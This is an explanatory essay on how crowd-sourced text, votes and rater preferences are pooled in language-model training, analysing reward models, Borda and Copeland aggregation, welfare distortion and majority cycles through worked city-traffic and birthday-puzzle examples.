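# Does human feedback average out into the typical view? What language models inherit and lose when they learn from crowds

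## How human text, votes and ratings enter a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, much of it written by people, and then adjust it with examples and judgments of good answers. Its replies depend on how training pools crowd output, meaning the text, votes and ratings of a very large number of people. No single person is asked what the model should reply.

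When many people's feedback is pooled, individual quirks may cancel out and leave the model with the typical view, meaning the view most often held or most widely accepted in some stated population. The effect of pooling depends on the question. If a user asks whether a city should close its centre to private cars, no fact settles the matter, and residents, shopkeepers and commuters want different things. Pooling their views could produce a compromise, the majority's position or wording that few people mind. If a user asks how many people must be in a room before two of them probably share a birthday, the right answer is 23, but most people who have never met the puzzle guess far too high. Collecting more guesses does not help, because the errors are mostly in the same direction.

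People contribute to a language model's data as writers, voters or raters. Writers produce the text. Voters, who include anyone who upvotes a post or links to a page, influence which text developers collect and keep. Raters judge the model's answers, either for pay or as ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button.

### Writers and voters

Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to make the token the author wrote a little more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which has been trained only to predict text.

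This procedure has no separate signal for truth or sincerity. A textbook, a joke and an advertisement all count in proportion to their length in tokens. A base model can answer the car question as a cyclist or a shopkeeper would, depending on the preceding text. Web pages about the birthday puzzle mostly give 23, because the people who write about it tend to know the answer. People who write about a question are not a representative sample of those who have an opinion on it, and in this case the difference makes the training text more accurate.

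The Allen Institute for AI has documented how much text its open models learn from. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used rule-based filters to cut them to 38.7 billion. The final mix for the main training stage ran to about 6 trillion tokens, and the team repeated documents that scored well on quality, so some writers' text counts more than once. The number of writers behind these documents is unknown, and a prolific poster may account for thousands of pages. Conversation makes up a minority of the text. In the dataset behind the institute's first model, which *OLMo* (2024) describes, general web pages supplied 2,180 billion tokens and Reddit supplied 80 billion.

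People's links and votes affect which documents are selected for training. A crawler finds pages by following links, so a page that nobody links to is hard to reach. Later, small programs called classifiers score each document for quality. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines quality as predicted usefulness for training, which is a proxy for later benchmark results. *DataComp-LM* (2024) built one widely used classifier with 200,000 examples of good text. Some of these were questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, each paired with its most upvoted answer. *GneissWeb* (2025) reuses that classifier for a later dataset. A fairly small number of votes can thus affect the selection among billions of documents, and neither dataset includes a count of the voters.

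### Raters

A base model continues text rather than answering requests, so it may well follow a question with three more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers, using the same next-token training as before. They then collect preference comparisons, each of which records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater chose.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is still the best public account of this stage. It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors screened by the company did the human work. The demonstration set had about 13,000 prompts and the comparison set had 33,000. For each comparison prompt, a rater ranked four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, so the whole set contained roughly 200,000 to 1.2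 million comparisons. The final stage used another 31,000 prompts, with no human labels.

Training data from forty people had a large effect on the model's answers. Raters preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, the base model of the same size, 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Separate raters who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the gain did not depend only on the personal tastes of the original forty. But these raters came from the same vendors, and the researchers described the result as alignment to a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves.

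A rater's choice also depends on things other than the rater's opinion. OpenAI asked its raters to infer what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. Its written instructions prioritized helpfulness during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A rater who dislikes cars may still pick the more even-handed answer about them. A rater can reliably pick the correct answer to the birthday puzzle, 23, only by knowing the puzzle or checking the answer. Lambert adds in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer need only be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Some forms let raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but training commonly uses only which answer they chose.

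Raters also often disagree. In the InstructGPT project, pairs of raters agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Developers have to combine these conflicting choices into a single training signal.

### From choices to one score

That job falls to the reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Developers fit it to predict raters' choices, nearly always under an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model:

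P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

P(A beats B) is the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B for a given prompt, r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point and 88% when A leads by two. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

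Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer an answer in favour of closing the city centre and 40 prefer one against. With only these two answers to fit, the best-fitting scores differ by 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40. If 70 of 100 raters prefer a confident "about 183" to "23" on the birthday question, the scores differ by 0.85 in favour of the wrong answer. The calculation is the same in both cases because the formula has no term for whether raters differ in their values or are mistaken.

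*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the usual reading of the formula, which treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around one shared truth. That reading is reasonable for the many tasks where answers can be checked and raters err independently, because pooling their ratings removes the noise. On the car question there may be no shared truth to recover, and fitting the scores amounts to holding an election under a rule that nobody deliberately chose. With enough data, it ranks answers as an old voting method called the Borda count would. Many developers also reduce several raters' labels to the majority's choice before they fit anything, so a 60–40 split is recorded the same way as a unanimous vote.

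The reward model must also score answers that no rater has seen. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well its predictions carry over to new people by splitting their raters into five groups and training on four at a time. The models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. The drop is modest, but all five groups came from the same screened team.

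### Pushing towards high scores

In the last step the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left unchecked, this would drive the model towards whatever odd text happens to fool the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities lie apart, which is zero when they match. If training found the best possible balance between score and penalty, the result would be:

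tuned(y | x) ∝ base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y))

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is a possible answer, and r(x, y) is the answer's score. The probability that the starting model gives that answer is base(y | x), and the probability after training is tuned(y | x). The starting model is usually the base model after fine-tuning on demonstrations. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total over all answers makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimisation strength, β, sets how strongly training favours high scores. Many papers, including the one on InstructGPT, use β for the weight of the penalty, which is one divided by the β in this formula.

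In the car example, the tuned model's answers depend heavily on β. If the starting model gives the two answers equal chances and the score gap is 0.41, as it was for the 60–40 split, then at β = 1 the tuned model's answer is to close the centre 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. With the same raters, the share rises to 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. On the birthday question, β = 5 would turn a 70% preference for the wrong answer into a wrong answer 99% of the time. These are idealised figures for two answers, and real training only approximates the formula, but Halpern and colleagues make the same general point that a small gap in scores can move a lot of probability when β is large.

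The people who wrote the training text still influence the model after it is tuned on ratings, because tuning multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that rises with the answer's score. An answer that hardly any writer would have produced therefore stays rare unless its score is very high.

### The mix since 2025

Developers have since changed much of this process. Many replace the separate reward model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as training the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. A further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces human judgment with a program that gives an answer one point if it meets a fixed rule and none otherwise. This works much better for the birthday question, because a program that checks for 23 will reject 183 however many people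 believe it. No such program exists for the car question, and *RubricHub* (2026) identifies this need for a clear ground truth as the method's main limit.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) reports that two kinds of feedback dominate when answers are hard to check automatically: preference comparisons, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. Some companies also write down general principles. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) says that the model's later training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document called Claude's constitution. The card also mentions paid workers who do "preference selection". Written principles make the aim of training easier to inspect, but someone must still choose them and decide which prevails when two conflict.

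Even the comparisons often come from machines. Olmo 3 is a clear example because its data are public. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) divides Olmo 3's preference data into three parts. In 125,000 pairs, a large model wrote one answer and a much smaller model wrote the other, and the large model's answer was automatically labelled the winner. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and the remaining 10,000 covered longer conversations. Human preferences reach such a model mostly indirectly, through what the judging and writing models had already learned from people.

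Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not public, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Documents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI confirm that human feedback is still in use, but little more. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data and states that chats on which users gave thumbs feedback may be used in training. Google (2026) lists "human-preference data" in its summary for Gemini. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, user interactions, data from vendors and professionals, and synthetic data from three earlier GPT models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives the number of raters or comparisons in these summaries.

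European Union law requires such summaries and has been enforced since August 2026. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), had found 80 of them and listed 46 models that lacked one. It grades each summary's transparency and usefulness from A+ to F. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+, Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+, and Apertus, an open Swiss model, an A and an A+. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and found training data to be among the most opaque subjects. The fall partly reflects changes to the questions and the addition of new companies, but some companies had also stopped disclosing information they used to share. Anyone who wants to trace a particular answer back to the people behind it has to use open models such as Olmo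 3 or rely on a four-year-old account of forty contractors.

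## What "average" and "typical" can mean, and which one each training stage produces

Suppose a city asks 100 residents on how many days a week it should close its centre to private cars. Forty say none, 25 say two and 35 say all seven. Each resident likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. The 40 could live with one day at most, the 25 with anything from one day to four, and the 35 with four days or more. Someone who asks for the average or typical answer could mean at least six things:

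| Sense | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The sum of the answers divided by the number of people | 2.95 days |
| Median | The middle answer when all are in order | 2 days |
| Majority winner | The answer that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes | 2 days |
| Most common answer | The answer that more people give than any other | 0 days |
| Broadest compromise | The answer that the most people can accept | 1 day, acceptable to 65 |
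| Random draw | The answer of one resident picked by chance | 0, 2 or 7 days, with chances of 40%, 25% and 35% |

Nobody asked for 2.95 days or for one day, so an average can be an answer that no one gave. A mean can only be calculated from numbers, and a median only from answers that can be put in order, so most questions people ask a chatbot have neither. The "typical view" was defined earlier as the view most often held or most widely accepted. Here, the view most often held is no closure, and the most widely accepted is one day.

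The median and the majority winner agree here only because everyone prefers options closer to their first choice. Suppose instead that the 35 think partial closures push traffic into other streets, and would rather have no closure than a partial one. No closure then beats two days by 75 votes to 25, and seven days by 65 to 35. The majority winner changes from two days to none, but the mean and median stay the same because no one's first choice has changed.

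A training stage's loss function, the measure of error that training minimizes, determines which of these senses applies. Developers seldom consider this when choosing the loss.

### Next-word prediction learns the whole spread

Suppose these residents all post online, and each post completes the sentence "The number of days should be" with "zero", "two" or "seven" in the proportions above. For each post, the loss in next-word prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word the author wrote. Averaged over all the posts, it is:

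loss = −Σ p(w) × log q(w)

Here p(w) is the share of authors who wrote the word w, and q(w) is the model's probability for it. Moving a little probability from one word to another lowers the loss whenever p(w)/q(w) is higher for the word that gains. The loss is therefore lowest when this ratio is the same for every word. Since p and q each add up to one, the ratio must then be 1, so q(w) = p(w). The best possible model gives 40% to "zero", 25% to "two" and 35% to "seven".

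With those probabilities the loss is 1.08. A model that puts 90% on "zero", the most common answer, and 5% on each of the others has a loss of 1.84. A model that puts all its probability on "three", the mean rounded to a whole number, has an infinite loss, because it gives no probability to any word that an author wrote. If a program must give a single number, the best answer depends on the loss. The mean, 2.95, minimizes the average squared distance from the residents' answers, and the median, 2, minimizes the average absolute distance.

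A base model that has learned its task perfectly writes like a randomly chosen writer of text similar to its prompt, with writers weighted by how much they wrote. Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses the same loss, so it pulls the model towards the spread of answers the demonstrators give.

Real base models manage this only roughly. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models and their tuned versions on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey of Americans. Each model answered many times in free text, as if it were a participant, and a second model sorted the replies into the survey's four options. Matching the real results would have required moving 25% to 27% of the base models' probability to a different option, compared with 37% to 46% for the tuned models. An even split over the four options would have scored 27%, so the base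 models were hardly better than that on this measure. They did much better on a measure that also counts how far apart the options are, beating the even split in 20 of 21 comparisons. This means they often missed the exact shares but put their probability near the right answers.

An even split across the options is a useful check on any claim that a model matches a population. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compared one tuned model's estimates of opinion with survey results from 66 countries and regions. Mongolia was the second-closest match because its survey answers were spread almost evenly over the options, much like the model's estimates.

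### Temperature moves the output towards the most common answer

To produce text, a program picks each next word at random according to the model's probabilities. It usually adjusts them first with a setting called the temperature, T:

chance of choosing w ∝ q(w)^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and the output is a random draw from them. Lower temperatures favour the most likely answer. In the example, the chances of "zero", "two" and "seven" go from 40%, 25% and 35% at T = 1 to about 46%, 18% and 36% at T = 0.5, and to 79%, 1% and 21% at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, the model always answers "zero". Above 1, the chances become more even, reaching 37%, 29% and 34% at T = 2. The same model can therefore give the answer of a random resident or of the largest group, depending on the temperature, which is unrelated to the residents' views.

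However, temperature acts on words, and the most common wording may not express the most common view. Suppose the 40 opponents of closure split evenly between "zero", "none", "never" and "no days", while all 35 supporters of a full closure write "seven". At a temperature near zero, the model now answers "seven", although opponents are still the largest group.

Tuned models tend to stay close to a single answer even at high temperatures. Grief-Albert and colleagues ran tuned models at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety, but the replies were still 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' replies were, measured by shared pairs of neighbouring words. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that a tuned model playing the same person gave the same answer every time on more than half of the questions in an opinion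 survey. This does little harm on questions where people agree. *SimBench* (2025) reports that tuned models come closer than base models to human answers on those questions, but are further off on questions that divide people.

Tuned models retain information about the spread of opinion, and they can report it when asked directly. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked for the percentages, the largest tuned model's error fell from 43% to 19%. Claude Opus 4.6, which they tested only this way, had an error of 14%. Asking a tuned model for the percentages is therefore a better way to learn what Americans think than treating its own answer as a sample of opinion.

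### Fitting scores to choices ranks answers by Borda score

The reward model has a different loss and produces a different kind of average. With enough data, it ranks answers as the Borda count would. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

The proof is short. Take one prompt with a fixed list of candidate answers. Assume unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and let every answer have its own score, which can move without affecting the rest. Write P(y, z) for the share of raters who prefer y to z, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) for the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model. The loss on the pair y and z is again a negative logarithm:

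−P(y, z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z, y) × log σ(r(z) − r(y))

If r(y) rises a little, this loss changes at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z), which is the predicted share of raters who prefer y minus the actual share. At the best fit, small changes to r(y) no longer help, so these differences must cancel out over all of y's opponents:

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y, z), summing over every z other than y

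Dividing the right-hand side by the number of opponents gives y's Borda score. The fitted scores therefore reproduce each answer's average win rate, though they may be wrong about any particular pair.

It remains to show that a higher Borda score means a higher r. Let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all candidates z, including y. When t = r(y), the term for y is σ(0), or one half, so f(r(y)) equals y's total wins plus one half. Every term increases with t, so f does too. One answer therefore has more total wins than another exactly when its r is higher.

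In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this for models trained on human feedback. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to rate players in a tournament.

### An election that the first choice of 60% loses

Suppose answer A recommends closing the centre every day, B recommends closing it at weekends, and C recommends leaving it open. Of 100 raters, 60 rank them A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so its Borda score, the average share of votes it gets against each of the other answers, is 0.6. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so its score is 0.7. C gets 40% against A and 0% against B, so its score is 0.2. B has the highest score, although 60 raters put A first and A wins both of its head-to-head votes.

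Setting C's score at zero, since only differences matter, the best fit gives A about 1.2 and B about 1.5. These scores imply the following predictions:

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts the wrong winner for A against B, even though its predictions still average 60% for A and 70% for B, as the proof requires. Three scores have only two independent gaps between them, so they can match all three percentages only if the third percentage is the one the other two imply. Sometimes majorities form a cycle, preferring a first answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a three-answer example to show that no set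 of scores can then match the majority in every comparison.

Such a result can arise in an ordinary electorate. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours, in which red wins the Borda count even though three of the five people rank blue first.

B wins only because C is among the candidates, even though C is nobody's first choice and every rater ranks it below B. Without C, A wins by 60 to 40. The Borda score depends on how often each alternative appears, so B wins if C makes up more than a fifth of the candidate answers, and A wins if it makes up less. In practice a language model writes the candidates, so the answers it tends to produce help determine which one wins. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this sensitivity to the choice of comparisons as a central weakness of the standard method.

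The theorem describes an ideal case. A real reward model scores millions of answers with one set of parameters, so it cannot adjust each score independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, the best fit can rank one answer above another even if every rater prefers the lower-ranked one. Borda is thus a good guide to the direction in which the loss pushes the scores, but the model's ranking may differ from it for a given pair of answers.

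### Majority labels give a different winner

Many developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair, which replaces the Borda count with another voting rule. P(y, z) becomes 1 if most raters prefer y and 0 if most prefer z. The same proof applies, but the sum of P(y, z) is now the number of head-to-head votes that y wins. Ranking candidates by that number is called the Copeland rule, and *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the fitted scores follow it.

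In the example, A wins two votes, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. The same 100 people who chose a weekend closure before have now chosen a daily one.

With labels this one-sided, pushing the scores further apart can always improve the fit, so no finite best fit exists. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large scores. The penalty adds a term that also rises with r(y), so the answers stay in the same order.

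Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary training often follows the majority even without this step. Paying two people to judge the same pair doubles the cost, so most comparisons have one rater and are recorded as a 100–0 split. They prove that the fitted model then gives the highest score to any answer that wins all its recorded comparisons. But the "majority" in each comparison may be a single rater. If a different random rater judges each of the three pairs above, A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time and B does so 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the three labels form a cycle and all the scores are equal. The 60–40 split also reappears across prompts when a reward model learns from thousands of similar ones, which brings back something like the Borda count. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the agreement with the majority largely incidental, a result of saving money on labels.

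According to *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026), the standard loss favours the majority's preferred answer on a single pair, and behaves like the Borda count only when one set of scores has to fit many pairs at once. The paper also constructs losses that imitate the Copeland rule and other voting rules, so developers could choose the rule deliberately.

### Bland, or hard to object to?

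Halpern and colleagues report an old criticism of the Borda count, that it rewards blandness. An answer that everybody ranks second can beat one that many people love and many others dislike. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that the usual training objectives amount to voting rules, most notably the Borda count, even when designers want to stay neutral about how to combine people's views. Any blandness that the rule causes would remain even with careful and representative raters.

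Defenders see the same fact as a strength. Weekend closure is the first or second choice of all 100 raters, while 40 put daily closure last. If the city must have one policy, there is a decent case for the one that nobody ranks last. A rule based only on majorities would let 60 people override 40 every time.

It would be easier to side with the defenders if the Borda score measured acceptance.

Comparisons record which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly, so weekends would get the same score whether the 60 who put them second found them acceptable or nearly useless. Including a weak alternative such as C can also raise an answer's score without making anyone like that answer more. The Borda winner is therefore often, but not always, the broadest compromise as the opening table defines it.

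The defence also assumes that one answer has to serve everyone. A city needs a single traffic policy, but a chatbot can write a different poem for each user, so a poem that no one minds is a poor target. On a factual question, wide acceptability is irrelevant. A vague reply to the birthday puzzle, such as "it depends on the group", might offend fewer raters than the correct answer, 23, but it would be useless.

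### Coherent people, incoherent totals

Each example so far concerns one question, but a chatbot answers many, and some of the answers bear on each other. Pooling can then go wrong in a way that none of the six averages fixes. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem, known as the discursive dilemma.

Suppose all 100 raters agree that the city should close its centre if, and only if, closure would clean the air and the shops would survive it. They disagree about the facts:

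| Raters | Would closure clean the air? | Would the shops survive? | Should the city close the centre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 33 | Yes | No | No |
| 33 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (67) | Yes (67) | No (66) |

Each rater's views are consistent. Most raters believe that closure would clean the air, most believe that the shops would survive, and most believe that the city should not close the centre. No one could consistently hold all three views along with the principle that all 100 raters accept, so no rater holds all three.

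List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no method, majority voting included, can guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective judgments if it accepts every coherent combination of individual views, counts everyone equally and applies the same rule to every question. The city therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements. It could vote on the two factual questions and deduce the policy, but it would then close the centre against the wishes of 66 people. Or it could vote on the policy alone and give no collective reasons for it.

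A base model partly avoids this problem because it learns which answers tend to occur together. If the author of a document has already answered yes to both factual questions, they will almost certainly favour closure, and the model continues the text accordingly. When the three questions are asked in separate conversations, the model doesn't have its earlier answers as context. If it drew each answer at random in the proportions above, it would give the contradictory combination about 30% of the time. Tuning on majority opinion makes this worse. The share rises to about 91% if reward scores are fitted separately to each question, yes and no start out equally likely, and the optimisation strength is β = 5.

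These figures are calculated as if the three questions were unrelated, which is too pessimistic for a real model. The same parameters produce all three answers, and the training text contains many arguments that connect them. But in preference comparisons, raters usually judge one reply at a time, so a rater can approve the majority position on each question without having to see the three answers together.

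## What is lost when many people's choices become one score

Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose one answer over another. The reward model reduces this to a gap of 0.41 between two scores, but very different groups could produce the same gap. The 60 may find the answer far better while the other 40 hardly care, or the 60 may hardly care while the 40 find it useless. All 100 may also be close to indifferent, each picking it six times in ten. Losing this detail matters little if raters share a goal and differ only by accident, but if they want different things, the detail determines which answer serves them best.

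### Strength of preference

Suppose answer A recommends closing the city centre to all private cars, and answer B recommends the same closure with exemptions for people who drive for work. Sixty people mildly prefer A, which is worth 1 to them, against 0.9 for B. The other 40 drive for work, so B is worth 1 to them and A is worth nothing. A wins the vote by 60 to 40, but B does far more good:

Total benefit of A = 60 × 1 + 40 × 0 = 60

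Total benefit of B = 60 × 0.9 + 40 × 1 = 94

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures such losses by welfare distortion, the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the trained model delivers. A value of 1 means nothing is lost. A model that always gives answer A has a distortion of 94/60, or about 1.57.

They assume that each rater follows a personal version of the Bradley-Terry model:

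chance of picking A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−η × (u(A) − u(B))))

Here u(A) and u(B) are the benefits of the two answers to that rater, on a scale from 0 to 1, and η is the rater's sharpness. A very sharp rater nearly always picks the better answer, however small the difference. (The paper's own symbol for sharpness is β, which above stands for optimisation strength.)

Under this assumption, people waver more when they care less, so their inconsistency reveals something about how much they care and can help the reward model rank the answers correctly. If η is 5, the 60 people with a mild preference pick A only 62% of the time, while the other 40 pick B 99% of the time. A then wins just 38% of all comparisons, and the reward model correctly ranks B first. It would rank A first only if η exceeded about 16, at which point people would pick an answer worth 0.1 more at least 83% of the time.

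That information can still fall well short. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater supplies one comparison and there are many candidate answers, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(η / 2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

The proof constructs an example population, here with η set to 10. About 4.8% of raters value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. The small group nearly always picks the special answer and the large group slightly favors the others, so every comparison splits 50–50 overall. The special answer has five times the average benefit of any other, but no amount of this data would identify it.

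For an ordinary reward model, with nothing holding the tuned model near its starting point, the paper proves a ceiling equal to the square of the same expression:

| Sharpness η | Chance of picking an answer worth 0.1 more | Distortion that no method can rule out | Proven ceiling for an ordinary reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 73% | 5 | 25 |
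| 20 | 88% | 10 | 100 |

These figures describe the worst possible population, and the loss in the city example is much smaller. The same issue affects Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. It ranks models by fitting the same formula, so the top model isn't necessarily the most useful on average.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model can make the result much worse. Suppose η is 10 and nearly all comparisons include a popular answer C that the starting model hardly ever writes. Almost everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but 2 people in 10,000 value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. A and B both lose to C almost every time, but B's few supporters give it slightly more wins than A, so the reward model scores B above A. Because C starts out so rare, the penalty stops tuning from raising it much. Tuning shifts the model towards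 B instead, although A is 500 times as beneficial on average. Gölz and colleagues prove that losses of this kind can grow exponentially with η.

The example works only if C turns up in comparisons over 20,000 times as often as A or B. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) traces the exponential growth to this mismatch between the answers that raters compare and those that the starting model writes. It proves that without a mismatch, distortion grows only in proportion to η, the best possible rate. The analysis assumes that developers cap extreme scores. According to a plain-language summary of the paper, the loss stays fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

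Developers can meet this condition by collecting comparisons of the starting model's own answers, but many don't. Olmo 3's comparisons, for example, used answers written by other models. How much such answers differ from the starting model's own is hard to say, because it depends on what counts as one answer. Two models may recommend a closure equally often but have very different chances of writing any particular page about it.

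Welfare distortion also rests on the disputed assumption that a benefit of 1 to one person equals a benefit of 1 to another. A defender of majority voting could reply that each rater deserves one vote, however strongly they feel, and that counting intensity would reward exaggeration. On a factual question like the birthday puzzle, strongly preferring 183 doesn't make it a better answer. Ignoring intensity matters most for advice, where it can leave 40 people with an answer that is useless to them.

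### Hidden context and minority preferences

A rater's choice depends on information the reward model isn't given, such as the rater's job, goals and instructions, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. Pooled data look the same whether 60 raters always prefer one answer and 40 always prefer the other, or all 100 waver and pick the first answer 60% of the time. A model that always gives the more popular answer fails the same 40 people every time in the first case, but disappoints nobody much in the second. Strong optimisation makes such a model likely. At β = 10, a 60–40 split produced the majority's answer 98% of the time.

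These failures add up across questions. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, imagines that 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer more caveats, and points out that one person can be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once. If three unrelated preferences each split 60–40, a model that followed the majority on all three would fully suit only 22% of people. Real preferences are often related, which would raise that share, but the people who side with the majority on every question can easily still be a minority.

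Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model give each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range is a warning that hidden context may be affecting people's choices. In their tests, allowing for this uncertainty made a chatbot harder to trick into giving harmful answers.

MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives priority to the group that the model serves worst. Gölz and colleagues note that its designers argue ordinary training can follow a majority group and ignore a minority. The method sorts raters into groups by their choices, fits a reward model to each group, and tunes the language model to raise the average score of the lowest-scoring group. In the city example, it would favour B, which is worth at least 0.9 to everyone, over A, which is worth nothing to 40 people.

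The drawback is that a tiny group can determine the outcome. If only 1 person in 100 drove for work, the method would still favour B, even though B's total benefit would be about 90 and A's would be 99. The method also needs enough data from every group to fit a separate reward model. The largest language model in the original experiments had seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

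### Majorities that form a cycle

Consistent raters can produce the majority cycles mentioned earlier. Let A now recommend closing the centre every day, B only at weekends, and C never. Suppose 35 raters rank them A, B, C, another 33 rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 32 rank them C, A, B. Each answer then loses to one of the others by about two to one. No set of scores can express a cycle, so the best fit makes all three nearly equal:

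| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 67% | 50% |
| B against C | 68% | 51% |
| C against A | 65% | 48% |

Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that raters barely care which answer they get. With strong enough optimisation, the tuned model would still choose A because its score is slightly higher than the others, even though 65 of the 100 raters prefer C to A.

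There is no right winner here for the reward model to identify. Whichever answer the language model gives, a large majority would prefer a different one. But the reward model's scores don't show that the raters are deeply split. A developer who knew about the split could train the language model to present all three options.

### Copies of the same answer

Language models often write the same answer in many wordings, and the number of wordings can change which answer wins. Suppose 60 raters prefer A and 40 prefer B, so A wins. Then we add a paraphrase of B that everyone finds slightly clumsier than the original. Like the unpopular third option in the earlier Borda example, the paraphrase raises B's score from 0.4 to 0.7, above A's 0.6, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

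Some copies do less harm. If raters tossed a coin between the two wordings of B, B's score would rise only to 0.45 and A would still win. Developers can also find and merge exact copies before training. Near copies are harder to deal with, and they become more common as models get better at paraphrasing.

Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and colleagues, who give each candidate answer a weight that reflects how distinctive it is. In their method, all possible answers are points in a space where similar answers lie close together. Each candidate's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate, so ten paraphrases split roughly the share that one would have had. If raters' preferences change smoothly across the space, adding a near copy barely changes the scores. However, someone has to choose the measure of similarity, and under a poor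 one, "close the centre" and "do not close the centre" might count as near copies.

### Preferences that everyone shares

As mentioned earlier, a reward model can even rank an answer below one that every rater likes less. A deliberately crude example shows how. Suppose the reward model can see only an answer's length, so its scores must either rise or fall with the number of words. There are four candidates, and all raters rank them in the same order:

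1. A correct answer of 300 words
2. The same answer with ten extra words that introduce an error
3. A thinner answer of 200 words
4. An even thinner answer of 100 words

The longer answer wins in five of the six possible pairs, so the best fit makes scores rise with length. The answer with the error then gets the highest score, although every rater prefers the correct one.

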